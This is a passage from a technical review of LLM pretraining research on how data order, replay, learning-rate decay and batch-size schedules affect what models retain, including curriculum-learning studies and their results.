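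Meta suggests that the largest model already had strong reasoning and could learn the task from the examples in a prompt, so it did not need training on similar problems. This explanation is plausible for GSM8K, where the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.8 and had little room to improve. It is less convincing for MATH, where the same model scored 73.8.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness instead offer the explanation that the large model hardly trained on the problems at all. According to the Llama 3 report, the batch size was 16 million tokens and the learning rate fell linearly to zero over the final 40 million tokens, or about three steps. The main schedule had already lowered the rate to 8 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of its peak. Even if all three steps had used that rate, together they would add up to 3% of a single step at the peak, so almost nothing from such a phase could remain in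 the final weights.

The arithmetic is correct, but it may not apply to the GSM8K and MATH test. The 40 million tokens belong to the late phase of the released model's training, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the data for that phase contained no training sets from common benchmarks. The test must therefore have been a separate experiment, and Meta does not report its token count or starting learning rate for either model.

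The test may have been much longer. Meta judged new datasets by running late phases of 40 billion tokens on a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model. A phase of that length would be 2,500 steps for the large model at its usual batch size. The small model's gain also suggests that its test lasted more than a few tiny steps.

Both explanations remain open. Meta's holds only if the large model trained on the problems properly and gained nothing, and the other holds only if the test copied the release schedule. Repeating the test on a large model with a longer phase or a higher starting learning rate could distinguish them, but neither team reports doing this.

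### Checking other published recipes

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness also reconstructed the learning-rate schedules of several published models and predicted their curves. For the study by Feng and colleagues, the predicted dip covers roughly the last 40% of the run, the length Feng and colleagues chose for their second phase. For OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model, the dip is much narrower and matches the late phase, the last 5.7% of training.

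The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Feng and colleagues' scores fluctuated across lengths by more than their advantage at 40%, and Ai2 did not compare different starting points for the OLMo 2 phase. The Cerebras team did not retrain any of these models with the data moved, so its predictions for them are untested.

The team does suggest a change for Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model from Huawei. Its last two phases, which focus first on mathematics and code and then on instruction data, both fall within the predicted dip. But the curve is already rising quickly during the mathematics and code phase, so starting that phase slightly earlier might have helped.

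The analysis also reinterprets an NVIDIA study by Parmar and colleagues, which trained a 15-billion-parameter model for 300 billion more tokens to find the best time to introduce curated data. The original run had stopped at a tenth of its peak learning rate. Continuing on the same ordinary data while the rate fell to zero raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 51.5%. Comparing a model trained further on curated data with the original model would therefore overstate the benefit of that data, because some of the gain would come from finishing the decay.

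### Where the curves stop being reliable

All the placement results are validation losses on text similar to the inserted data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness did not test whether better placement of code or mathematics helped the model write more correct programs or give more correct answers. They warn that stronger retention may come partly from memorisation, possibly at the expense of general reasoning. They also did not study whether the curves differ for facts, worked solutions and instructions.

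The dip also gets shallower as the number of training tokens per parameter grows, so position should matter most when that number is low. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had trained on more than 500 before its late phase began. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token behave as if they had trained on fewer tokens, and their curves dip earlier and further. Very large batches change the shape of the curve because each example has little influence on the update.

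Exact memorisation may not follow the same pattern. One study of the Pythia models, which are open research models, found that when a passage appeared in training had little effect on whether the model could reproduce it word for word. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness suggest that word-for-word recall is too coarse to reflect smaller changes in loss. They also disagree with the finding, from a method for tracing the influence of training data, that the earliest steps have a strong effect, because their own curves show almost none.

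In theory, a learning rate that falls steeply enough could cancel the loss of old updates and flatten the curve. But schedules that fall so quickly have performed worse in earlier work, probably because early updates come from a poor model and are worth forgetting.

The most serious limitation of the re-evaluation loss curve is that a developer can use it to place data within a schedule but not to choose the schedule. Within one schedule, a lower point on the curve reliably meant a better slot for the code. But code in the last tenth of a run whose learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak gave a lower validation loss than code in many slots under decay to zero, even though its re-evaluation loss was higher. In the continuation test, the highest learning rate produced both the deepest dip in the curve and the worst validation loss. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness speculate that a model can fit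 its training batches either by memorising them or by learning patterns that carry over to new text, and that the curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

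## Choosing the data, learning-rate and batch-size schedules together

To choose data order, learning rate and batch size together, researchers have to train the same model under many combinations of the three. Much of this work grew out of a dispute over replay, the mixing of general text into curated data. Developers usually use replay to limit forgetting. If that were its only effect, it should slightly hurt the model's performance on the curated subject, because general text replaces some of the curated data.

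### Replay and the loss on curated data

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang of Stanford University found the opposite. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens each, almost all from C4, a filtered web corpus. The target data, on which they judged the models, was 4 million tokens of mathematical web pages, code or instruction tasks. They chose this proportion, about 0.1%, because a real run might have 10 billion tokens from one domain among 10 trillion.

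Models this small score no better than chance on benchmarks, so Kotha and Liang measured the loss on held-out target text instead. To convert losses into amounts of data, they trained a reference recipe on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to estimate how much target data the reference recipe would need to match the loss of any other run. One recipe is twice as data-efficient as another if the weaker one would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

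In one set of experiments that followed the usual fine-tuning setup, the model trained on C4 under a cosine learning-rate schedule, then on the target data under a new cosine schedule with a reset optimiser. Mixing unseen C4 text into the second stage, and shortening the first stage to keep the total number of steps the same, raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.87 for instruction tasks, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

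Another set of experiments used a single warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule for the whole run, as a late phase of pretraining would. For mathematics, decaying the learning rate over the last 10% of the run was 28 times as data-efficient as decaying it throughout. Replay then multiplied data efficiency by a further 1.53 for code, 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instruction tasks. Moving some target data into the first stage, in addition to using replay, raised the factors for mathematics and instruction tasks to 2.49 and 4.80. In these two domains, the usual approach of putting all the target data last without replay gave the worst loss of any combination. Once three quarters of the target data appeared in the first stage, replay no longer helped.

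Kotha and Liang offer two explanations for why replay helps. The loss jumps during the first few steps on target data, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more steps to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting to a small target set. It did so in a toy regression problem with 400 dimensions, but a standard penalty on large weights reduced overfitting more. Tuning weight decay, the closest equivalent in language models, made little difference.

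Replay may also have helped partly because it moved target data to steps with a higher learning rate. Each run lasted 1,024 steps, and the target set filled one batch. The models could repeat it 32 times before overfitting, so without replay the target data occupied the last 32 steps. By then the learning rate had been falling for about 70 steps, and it averaged 16% of its peak over those last 32. If half of the second stage is replay, the same target data spreads over 64 steps, and the average rate is 31% of the peak. With three quarters replay, the average is 60%. This cannot explain the fine-tuning results, because a separate cosine schedule gives the target data an average rate of about half the peak whatever the share of replay.

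Kotha and Liang also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation test and 2% on Basque questions. The replayed text added steps instead of replacing earlier ones, so the gains required extra compute. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) found that a larger model was a better use of compute than heavy replay, but a worse one than a small share of replay.

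### The same data under three learning-rate rules

If the learning rate explains part of the benefit, replay should stop helping when late data is trained on at a high rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) tested this in more than 250 runs. Most runs continued training a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant rate. The continuation lasted 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, and mathematical web pages from the FineMath collection made up 10%, 25% or 47.75% of it. No run repeated the mathematics, and at each percentage every run used the same number of mathematics tokens, so only the timing of those tokens varied.

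The study used two kinds of data schedule. Let T be the number of steps in the continuation, α the overall share of mathematics, and γ_end the share at the end of the run. The two-stage schedule starts with web text alone, then jumps to γ_end and stays there:

$$\gamma(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < \tau \\ \gamma_{\text{end}} & t \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \tau = T\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

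The gradual schedule also starts with web text alone, then raises the share of mathematics in a straight line:

$$\gamma(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < \tau \\ \gamma_{\text{end}}\,\dfrac{t-\tau}{T-\tau} & t \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \tau = T\left(1-\frac{2\alpha}{\gamma_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

The formulas for τ keep the mathematics budget fixed. With a 10% budget, a two-stage schedule that ends on pure mathematics switches at the 90% mark. If it ends on a mixture that is one fifth mathematics, it switches at the halfway point, and the rest of the second half is replay. A gradual schedule that ends on pure mathematics starts at the 80% mark.

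The study paired these with three learning-rate rules. The rate stayed at its peak, fell linearly to a fiftieth of the peak over the whole continuation, or began that decline only when mathematics entered. The table shows two-stage runs with the 10% budget, including one with a shorter decay. The second column gives the average learning rate while the model trained on mathematics tokens, calculated from the schedules.

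| Data and learning rate | Average rate on the mathematics (% of peak) | Loss on held-out mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics last, decay throughout | 7 | 1.679 |
| One-fifth mathematics in the second half, decay throughout | 27 | 1.611 |
| Mathematics spread evenly, decay throughout | 51 | 1.620 |
| Pure mathematics last, decay from its arrival | 51 | 1.539 |
| Pure mathematics last, constant rate | 100 | 1.542 |
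| Pure mathematics last, decay over its last 40% | 80 | 1.516 |

When the learning rate fell throughout the continuation, mixing worked best, as Kotha and Liang had found. At a constant rate the ranking reversed, and the final loss was steadily lower the purer the second stage was. The best row's perplexity is about 15% lower than the worst row's, with the same training tokens.

The loss depends on more than the average learning rate. Two rows in the table have an average of 51%, but the run with the mathematics at the end did much better than the one that spread it evenly. Late placement therefore helps in itself, but a decay over the whole continuation outweighs this benefit. Part of the gap may come from the web text, which received a higher learning rate in the better run.

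Replay mattered less when there was more mathematics data. Under full decay, the best and worst two-stage mixtures differed in loss by 0.068 with the 10% budget, 0.031 with 25% and 0.007 with 47.75%. To check whether chance could explain these gaps, the team repeated six configurations twice each with different or reordered data, and the losses varied by about 0.002 or less. All the repeats started from the same checkpoint as the originals, so they do not measure how much separately pretrained models would differ.

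The reversal also appeared in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Its pretraining continued for another 4 or 10 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. Spreading the mathematics evenly worked better when the learning rate decayed throughout the continuation, while putting it unmixed at the end worked better when the rate was constant.

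### When the decay should begin

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also tested schedules between a constant learning rate and a decay that starts when the mathematics data enters. In each of 19 sweeps, it held the data schedule fixed and varied when the decay began. The best decay in every sweep covered only the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics data, and it gave a loss 0.010 to 0.063 lower than a constant rate did.

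In the 630-million-parameter model, the best length was 40% for two-stage schedules and 20% for gradual ones. In the mixture-of-experts model, it was 20% and 10%, respectively. A gradual schedule needs twice as long to use the same budget, so within each model the two kinds of schedule worked best with about the same number of decay steps. In the 10-billion-token runs of the mixture-of-experts model, for example, both did best with 119 steps. The result held when Python code replaced the mathematics. However, the sweeps from two earlier checkpoints were coarse and covered only 20% and 40% besides the standard rules.

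The advice to delay the decay has good support for late phases of hundreds or thousands of steps, but little for very short ones. In Kotha and Liang's WSD runs without replay, the decay covered 10% of the run, more than three times the period that contained the target data. By this advice that was far too long, yet when they varied the decay length for the same data order, the best values lay between 5% and 10% of the run. With only 32 steps of target data, a decay over the last 40% of them would last about 13 steps, perhaps too few for the noise to die away. Their target data was also a single batch repeated 32 times, whereas the FineMath runs never repeated any data.

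The results also seem to conflict with the placement test by Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, in which code worked best in the last tenth of a run with linear learning-rate decay to zero. But the models in that test started from random weights, and their early updates lost much of their effect by the end. The FineMath runs continued a pretrained model, with weight decay that was weak for a continuation of this length. Under full learning-rate decay, an update from the first step would keep about 77% of its size until the end, so the last tenth of the steps has little effect by comparison.

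### What the curated subject gains and general text loses

In the FineMath study, schedules with a lower mathematics loss had a higher loss on general web text when the learning rate was constant, and usually also when it began to decay at the start of the mathematics data. Replay therefore still protects against forgetting even where it no longer helps with the curated subject. When the rate decayed throughout the continuation, however, mixing the data earlier improved both losses.

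Gradual schedules made the web-text loss less sensitive to the final share of mathematics, so they need less careful tuning. With the best decay for each, gradual and two-stage schedules differed little in mathematics loss. In the 630-million-parameter model, two-stage schedules had a lower loss by 0.005 to 0.017. In the mixture-of-experts model, the gradual schedule did better with 4 billion tokens, and the two were about equal with 10 billion.

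Changing the data gradually has another benefit in mixture-of-experts models. Just before an abrupt switch, one such model spread web text almost evenly over its experts but sent far more mathematics to some experts than to others. The training objective penalizes uneven use of the experts, so this penalty jumped at the switch and took about 80 steps to subside. Gradual schedules caused no comparable jump, even at the same learning rate.

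### A quadratic model of the reversal

The study explains the reversal with a simple model of training. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and the weights fall into three groups. Both kinds of text train one group, only mathematics trains another, and only web text trains the third. Every step also adds random noise to all the weights. Web text therefore disturbs the mathematics-only weights without correcting them. In this model the expected final loss on mathematics is

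$$A + \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i R(0)} + \tfrac{h}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\nu_i\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i R(s)}\,ds$$

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

The sums run over the mathematics-only weights. For each weight, θ_i(0) is the error at the start, λ_i is the steepness of the bowl and ν_i is the variance of the noise. A is the loss from the shared weights, which does not depend on the data schedule, and h is the time between steps. R(s) is the learning rate summed over all training on mathematics after time s. The first sum is the starting error that training has not yet removed, and the second is accumulated noise.

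At a constant learning rate, R(0) and the leftover error are the same wherever the mathematics data is placed. Placing all of it at the end is the best schedule because it makes R(s) as large as possible at every moment, so as much mathematics as possible follows each disturbance and corrects it.

When the learning rate falls, mathematics data used late in training adds less to R(0). Moving some of it earlier reduces the starting error further and removes more of the earliest noise, but leaves more of the noise from the period in between. The study proves that a final stage of pure mathematics is no longer the best schedule if the rate falls linearly by more than 37% of its peak and the share of mathematics is small enough. In the experiments, the rate falls to a fiftieth of its peak, so the share must be below about 62%, and all three budgets meet this condition.

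Under linear learning-rate decay, the best data schedule has three parts, provided the run is long enough and further assumptions hold about how steepness varies among the weights. It begins with web text alone, then mixes in a growing share of mathematics as the learning rate falls, and ends with mathematics alone. The gradual schedules in the experiments resemble this only loosely.

The model also supports delaying the decay. During the long stretch of web text, noise builds up in the mathematics-only weights, and only training on mathematics can remove it. If the share of mathematics is small, there is little time to do this, so the learning rate needs to be high when the mathematics arrives. A short decay at the end then reduces the noise from the last steps. Under these assumptions, the best decay always starts after the mathematics enters.

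The model leaves out the AdamW optimiser. It also assumes that web text adds noise to weights that web text never trains, which is hard to check in a real network. The main evidence for the model is that it predicts the ranking seen in the experiments.

### Why a larger batch acts like a lower learning rate

The tests by Zhou and colleagues suggested that the ratio of learning rate to batch size is what matters late in training. To see why, suppose a model trains on N examples with batch size B and learning rate η, which takes N/B steps. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the weights move a distance proportional to η × N/B. Each step adds noise with variance proportional to η²/B, so the total noise variance is proportional to N(η/B)². Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B. Doubling the batch size therefore has the same effect as halving the learning rate,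 since either one halves the movement and cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

The match is exact only for this simplified update, because AdamW rescales each gradient by its typical size, which depends on the noise. In practice, a high learning rate makes each step longer, which can destabilise training. A small batch instead lets the model take more steps of the same length, but it uses the hardware less efficiently.

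### A scaling law that includes data quality

*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (May 2026), by Zhitao Zhu and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, develops a theory in which the batch size varies and the learning rate stays constant. The theory describes a linear regression problem in which the model learns to predict labels from features. High-quality and low-quality data share the same underlying rule, but low-quality data has noisier labels. The expected error after training time t, leaving out constant factors, is

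$$t^{-s} + \eta\int_0^t K(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$$

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, b is the batch size and σ² is the label noise of the data in use at the time. The first term is the signal, the part of the rule that the model has not yet learned. It shrinks with more steps at a rate set by the exponent s. Taking four times as many steps cuts it to a sixteenth when s = 2, but only to half when s = 0.5. The second term is accumulated noise, which cleaner data and larger batches reduce. The function K describes how old noise fades, and the exponent β > 1 describes how quickly curvature drops from the steepest directions to the flattest.

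A fixed budget of D tokens forces a choice between the two terms. Smaller batches give more steps and lower the first term, but they raise the second. If the batch grows over the run in the best possible way, the noise term is proportional to T^(1/β)/D, where T is the total training time. Setting this equal to the signal term T^(−s) shows that the ideal T grows in proportion to

$$D^{\,1/(s+1/\beta)}$$

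Zhu and colleagues call a problem noise-limited if s is greater than 1 − 1/β. The ideal training time then grows more slowly than the budget, so a developer can use larger batches. If s is smaller, the problem is signal-limited. Reaching the ideal training time would then take more steps than the tokens allow, even at the smallest batch the hardware can run efficiently, so the best option is to keep the batch at that minimum for nearly the whole run.

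The best use of high-quality data depends on whether training is noise-limited or signal-limited. In the noise-limited case, the batch size should grow throughout the run, but at any given point it should be proportional to the variance of the label noise. Curated data with a quarter of the noise variance should therefore come in batches a quarter of the size, so that the model takes four times as many steps per token with the same amount of noise in each. In the signal-limited case, low-quality data should come first and high-quality data last, with the batch size kept at its minimum until a short final stretch, when it grows.

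The law also gives a rule for placing the data when the batch-size schedule is already fixed. Replacing a noisy batch with a clean one at time t reduces the final error in proportion to K(T − t)/b(t), but costs b(t) tokens of scarce data. The benefit per token is therefore

$$\frac{K(T-t)}{b(t)^2}$$

With a constant batch size, this is largest at the end of the run. Increasing the batch size during the run reduces the advantage of the end. If the batch size grows in proportion to the square root of K(T − t), every position is equally good, and if it grows faster, earlier positions are better.

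Zhu and colleagues checked the theory on simulated regression problems with 500 features, where its assumptions hold. As they increased the data budget, the error fell with exponents of −0.81 in the noise-limited case and −0.51 in the signal-limited case, close to the predicted −0.80 and −0.50. For language models, nobody can measure s, β or the noise variances directly, so the theory can guide the shape of a schedule but not its numerical values.

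### The Drop-Stable-Rampup recipe

A language model learns many things at once, and they may fall into different regimes. Zhu and colleagues believe that general knowledge is mostly noise-limited, while mathematical reasoning and some kinds of coding are signal-limited. Their late-phase recipe, Drop-Stable-Rampup, is meant to suit both. It lowers the batch size when the curated data arrives, keeps it low for a while and then raises it again.

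They worked out the details on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.4 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. The model had already trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the late phase added 108 billion tokens of reasoning and coding material. The batch first fell from 4,096 sequences to 512 and stayed there for about a quarter of the phase's tokens. Over the next three eighths, it rose in equal increments while the learning rate stayed the same. For the last three eighths, the batch was back at 4,096 and the learning rate fell linearly to about 6% of its peak, which continued to reduce the noise in the updates without even larger batches.

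This schedule takes about 11,200 steps, compared with 3,200 at a constant batch size of 4,096. The small batches use the hardware less efficiently, so the phase took about 1.1 times as long. Ordinary pretraining usually needs large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so Zhu and colleagues propose reducing the batch size only in the much shorter late phase.

The recipe does not follow the theory exactly in either regime. The drop comes from the noise-limited case, where its size should match the ratio of the noise variances, but Zhu and colleagues did not estimate that ratio for their data. The flat stretch comes from the signal-limited case, where the batch would have been at its minimum from the beginning. They chose the length of the flat stretch by the loss on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, which are also among the 14 benchmarks they used to compare schedules. The choice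 probably mattered little, because every length they tried, including zero, gave a higher overall score than a WSD and a cosine schedule.

They also tested the drop in batch size on ordinary pretraining data, where the theory does not justify it, and a batch size that only grew did slightly better. On the curated data, a constant batch size of 2,048 took more steps than the dropping schedule in the same experiment but did worse. The gain therefore depends on when the small batches come, not just on the number of steps.

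### Where the two theories agree and differ

Both theories describe plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss with fresh data throughout, so neither covers the repeated data in Kotha and Liang's experiments. They differ most in why curated data helps. In the FineMath study's model, curated data helps because of its subject, which trains weights that web text never reaches. In the regression model of Zhu and colleagues, the model learns the same rule from curated data as from web text, but with less error because the data is of higher quality. Real late mixtures usually change both subject and quality, and which theory fits better depends on which change matters more.

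Even so, much of their practical advice is the same. If the learning rate and batch size both stay constant, curated data should come last. Strong cooling (lowering the learning rate or raising the batch size) toward the end weakens the case for late placement. Cooling works best when it starts after the curated data arrives and is short compared with the time spent on that data. Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route, recommending a milder learning-rate decay for sorted data.

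The two models lead to different advice on mixing. In the regression model, replay never improves the result, because at any moment either curated or ordinary data alone is at least as good as a mixture of the two. In the FineMath study's model, a mixture is best for part of a run with a falling learning rate. The models differ because only the FineMath model contains weights that one kind of text cannot train. Both models evaluate the result on a single target, so neither penalizes forgetting general text.

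The theories also differ on how high the effective learning rate should be when the curated data arrives. The FineMath experiments never raised the learning rate above its pretraining value, and their best runs stayed at that value for most of the mathematics. Drop-Stable-Rampup cuts the batch to an eighth, which by the η/B rule is like multiplying the learning rate by eight. Zhu and colleagues did not compare this with a higher learning rate at the original batch size. That comparison would show whether the benefit comes from the higher effective learning rate or from taking many short steps.

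The best length for the final cooling may also depend on the length of the run. In the signal-limited case, the final rise in batch size takes up a smaller share of longer runs. With s = 0.5 and β = 3, the share should be about 9% smaller in a late phase 2.5 times as long. In the FineMath experiments, the best decay took the same share of the mathematics stage after 4 billion tokens as after 10 billion, but the nearest alternatives were half and twice as long, so the sweeps were too coarse to detect a 9% change.

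## The case for random order

The FineMath study needed more than 250 training runs to find good joint schedules, and the best data schedule changed with the learning-rate rule. Developers can skip that search by shuffling the corpus, so that every batch is a random sample. In *Generative Curriculum Learning*, Maini (2026) implemented representative curriculum methods, which train on the data in a chosen order, and found that their results did not carry over between corpora. One method raised results by 6 percentage points on one corpus and lowered them by 6 on another. Only uniform sampling, which amounts to random order, was robust to the choice of corpus.

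A developer usually trains a large model only once. If an ordering method can help or hurt depending on the corpus, a good result on someone else's data is weak evidence that the method will help on the developer's own, and random order at least avoids the six-point loss.

The way training works suggests why the sign can flip. With shuffled data, the expected gradient of every batch is the gradient of the loss on the whole corpus. If the developer sorts documents by a score, the expected gradient at step t is instead

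$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = \nabla L_{s(t)}(\theta_t)$$

where L_s is the loss on documents with scores near s, and s(t) is the score the run has reached by step t. Training then follows a moving target, and the finished model fits best the documents from the steps it retains best, often those near the end. Sorting helps if those documents resemble the test. The same score may put textbooks last in one corpus and keyword lists last in another.

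Maini blames the practice of imposing an order on an existing corpus. A corpus that wasn't designed to be progressive may lack the material a model needs at each stage, or any signal for sorting it.

### Writing the order into the data

Maini's alternative is to specify the stages first and then generate synthetic data for each one. For mathematics, this meant rewriting problems at the difficulty of school grades 1 to 7. Models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on these problems in either grade order or random order. The models trained in grade order scored 3 to 6 points higher on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The scores are pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. The advantage also held for code.

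Both orders used the same data, so the difference comes from where the data was placed, and it appears on multi-step problems. A 3-point gain on MATH-500 alone could be chance, since the standard error of a score near 50% on 500 problems is about 2 points, but the gains appeared at both model sizes. The gains may be smaller when a model gets only one attempt, as in most evaluations.

This result narrows the case for random order, but shuffling remains the safe choice for text with no built-in progression, which makes up nearly all of a web corpus.

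### Earlier results that did not repeat

*Do Data-based Curricula Work?* (2021) tested several complexity measures and sampling strategies on BERT and T5, two earlier language models. The curricula did not reliably improve quality or shorten training, and often made results worse. *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling* (Campos, 2021) tested a range of linguistically motivated orders and found no compelling evidence that they helped on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

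*QuRating* (2024) used a newer kind of score, a rating of how much expertise a text requires. Two models trained on the same 30 billion tokens, one from low to high expertise and the other from high to low. Compared with random order, the average benchmark score rose by 0.6% with the low-to-high order and 0.5% with the reverse. Because the two gains are nearly equal, a progression from easy to hard can't explain them. They may be noise, or sorting may help a little in either direction. Only the low-to-high order improved perplexity on held-out text.

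In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of data order on mathematics directly, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 problems in different orders and scored each model on 512 problems per benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed, relative to random order, when they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps.

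| Model | GSM8K, few steps first | GSM8K, many steps first | MATH, few steps first | MATH, many steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.8 | +2.5 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.6 | +5.3 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.2 | +8.4 | +3.3 | +1.8 |

Starting with the long problems helped all three models on GSM8K, contrary to the usual advice to begin with easy material. Those runs ended with problems that had few steps, like those in GSM8K. Starting with short problems helped two of the models on MATH, which contains harder problems. Both patterns are consistent with models doing best on the kind of problem they saw last and gaining nothing from the progression itself. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller changes could be noise.

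Jia and colleagues sorted problems by four measures of difficulty, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and all eight orders lowered Mistral's score on MATH. They conclude that no curriculum is best across models and tasks.

### Six scores and two hundred models

The largest study in favour of ordering is by Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of filtered English web text. They chose six difficulty scores that overlap little:

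- how far a compression program can shrink the text
- the average number of tokens per word
- Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula
- lexical diversity, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is
- the length of the text in tokens
- its perplexity under a language model

For each score they tried a strict sort and several gentler schedules. In the gentler ones, they divided the corpus into ten groups of equal size by difficulty and shuffled the text within each group. Training then moved through the groups from easy to hard. A "quadratic" version gives group i the following share of the T training tokens:

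$$t_i = T\,\frac{(i+1)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}(j+1)^2}$$

An "interleaved" version goes through all ten groups in order ten times. The table lists the best gains in average accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with random order.

| Order | Difficulty score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sort | Lexical diversity | 1.8% |
| Quadratic | Length in tokens | 1.1% |
| Quadratic | Flesch Reading Ease | 1.6% |
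| Interleaved | Compression | 2.2% |
| Strict sort, then 10 billion shuffled tokens | Lexical diversity | 2.6% to 3.5% |

In the successful settings, ordered runs also reached the random run's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The advantage of the strict sorts shrank after about 4 billion tokens, and most finished level with random order or slightly above it.

These are the best results from some thirty combinations of score and schedule, and others did no better than random order. With the interleaved schedule, only two of the six scores gave a consistent gain. Repeating six successful settings twice, from data sampling onward, gave similar results on average, so chance is unlikely to explain their gains. But a developer can't use the repeats to choose a score for a new corpus.

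The quadratic schedule changes the mix of data as well as its order. By the formula, the hardest group supplies 24% of the tokens and the easiest less than 1%, while the random run draws on all groups equally. The gains of 1.1% and 1.6% therefore combine the effect of the data mix with the effect of its order.

A similar problem affects any comparison that uses a run's best checkpoint, because a sorted run that peaks early has not yet trained on its hardest and noisiest text. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues checked this by shuffling the data that some sorted runs had seen before their best checkpoint and training new models on it. These models did better than models trained on the full data in random order but worse than the sorted runs, so part of the gain came from filtering and part from the order itself.

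Their most practical result is in the last row of the table, where sorted data serves only as a warmup. The gain held at about 3.1% when they extended the method to 100 billion tokens. This seems to conflict with the finding of Bergsma, Dey and Hestness that the earliest steps have almost no lasting effect. But weight decay was weak and the runs were short, so an update from the first step would keep 69% of its size after 20 billion tokens, or about 18,500 steps.

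The learning rate in these runs also never decayed, which favours ordered data if Luo and colleagues are right that earlier curricula failed because of decay. None of the eight benchmarks contains multi-step mathematics or code, so the study offers no direct evidence about either.

### Sorting by what a stronger model gains

Scores such as text length and readability were built for human readers and may not match what is difficult for a model. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) replaces them with estimates of how much each document affects a model's output. To get these estimates, a developer first has to train another model on randomly ordered data.

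Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Curriculum*, also derive difficulty from models. They train a weak model and a strong one on the same data and compute the perplexity difference of each text x:

$$\text{PD}(x) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{weak}}(x) - \text{PPL}_{\text{strong}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{weak}}(x)}$$

If a text has a perplexity of 20 under the weak model and 12 under the strong one, its PD is 0.4. A high PD means the text becomes much more predictable as a model improves, so the curriculum places it later. Random characters have high perplexity but low PD, because neither model can predict them. The weak model had 100 million parameters and the strong one 700 million or 1.3 billion.

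The method does not sort the corpus by PD. It splits the data into a low half and a high half, and lowers the share of the low half along an S-shaped curve as training progresses from p = 0 to p = 1:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(p-0.5)}}$$

The constant a sets how abrupt the change is. Both halves contribute as many tokens in total as in random order. The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense for models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. "Educational value" is a rating from *QuRating*.

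| Score used | Full sort, either direction | Gradual shift from low to high | Gradual shift from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity difference | 53.0 and 53.1 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| Perplexity | 46.3 and 46.0 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| Educational value | 53.6 and 53.7 | 53.9 | 53.7 |

Random order scored 53.5. Full sorting by perplexity scored 7 points lower, and every other full sort was within half a point of random order. Zhang, Xu and colleagues state that sorting by rising PD can outperform random order, but it does so only on some of the tests, not on average. They attribute the weak results to a lack of variety within each batch. The gradual shifts also stayed within half a point of random order, except for their own method, which gained 1.2 points.

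The gain was larger in a second experiment, where models with 3 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens of English and Chinese. The average score on seven benchmarks was 50.8 with random order and 54.9 with the curriculum. Most of the gain came from MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks, where the model trained in random order scored 27 to 28%, barely above guessing, and the one trained with the curriculum scored about 36%. On the other four benchmarks, the gain averaged about 1 point. The curriculum may have helped the model start to answer exam questions earlier, in which case the gap might narrow with more training. The experiment compared the curriculum only with random order, not with the reverse order.

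Unlike *Beyond Random Sampling*, this study used a cosine schedule, and late placement still helped. It is the best evidence here that a non-random order can help under ordinary pretraining conditions, but again the study did not test multi-step mathematics or code.

### Difficulty and source change together

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, examined the text a model receives when its training corpus is sorted by difficulty. They trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, papers and other sources. They cut the corpus into samples of 2,048 tokens and sorted these by one of three linguistic scores, which measure the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. A fourth set of runs used the same samples in random order. At 1 billion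 parameters, they compared only verb variety with random order.

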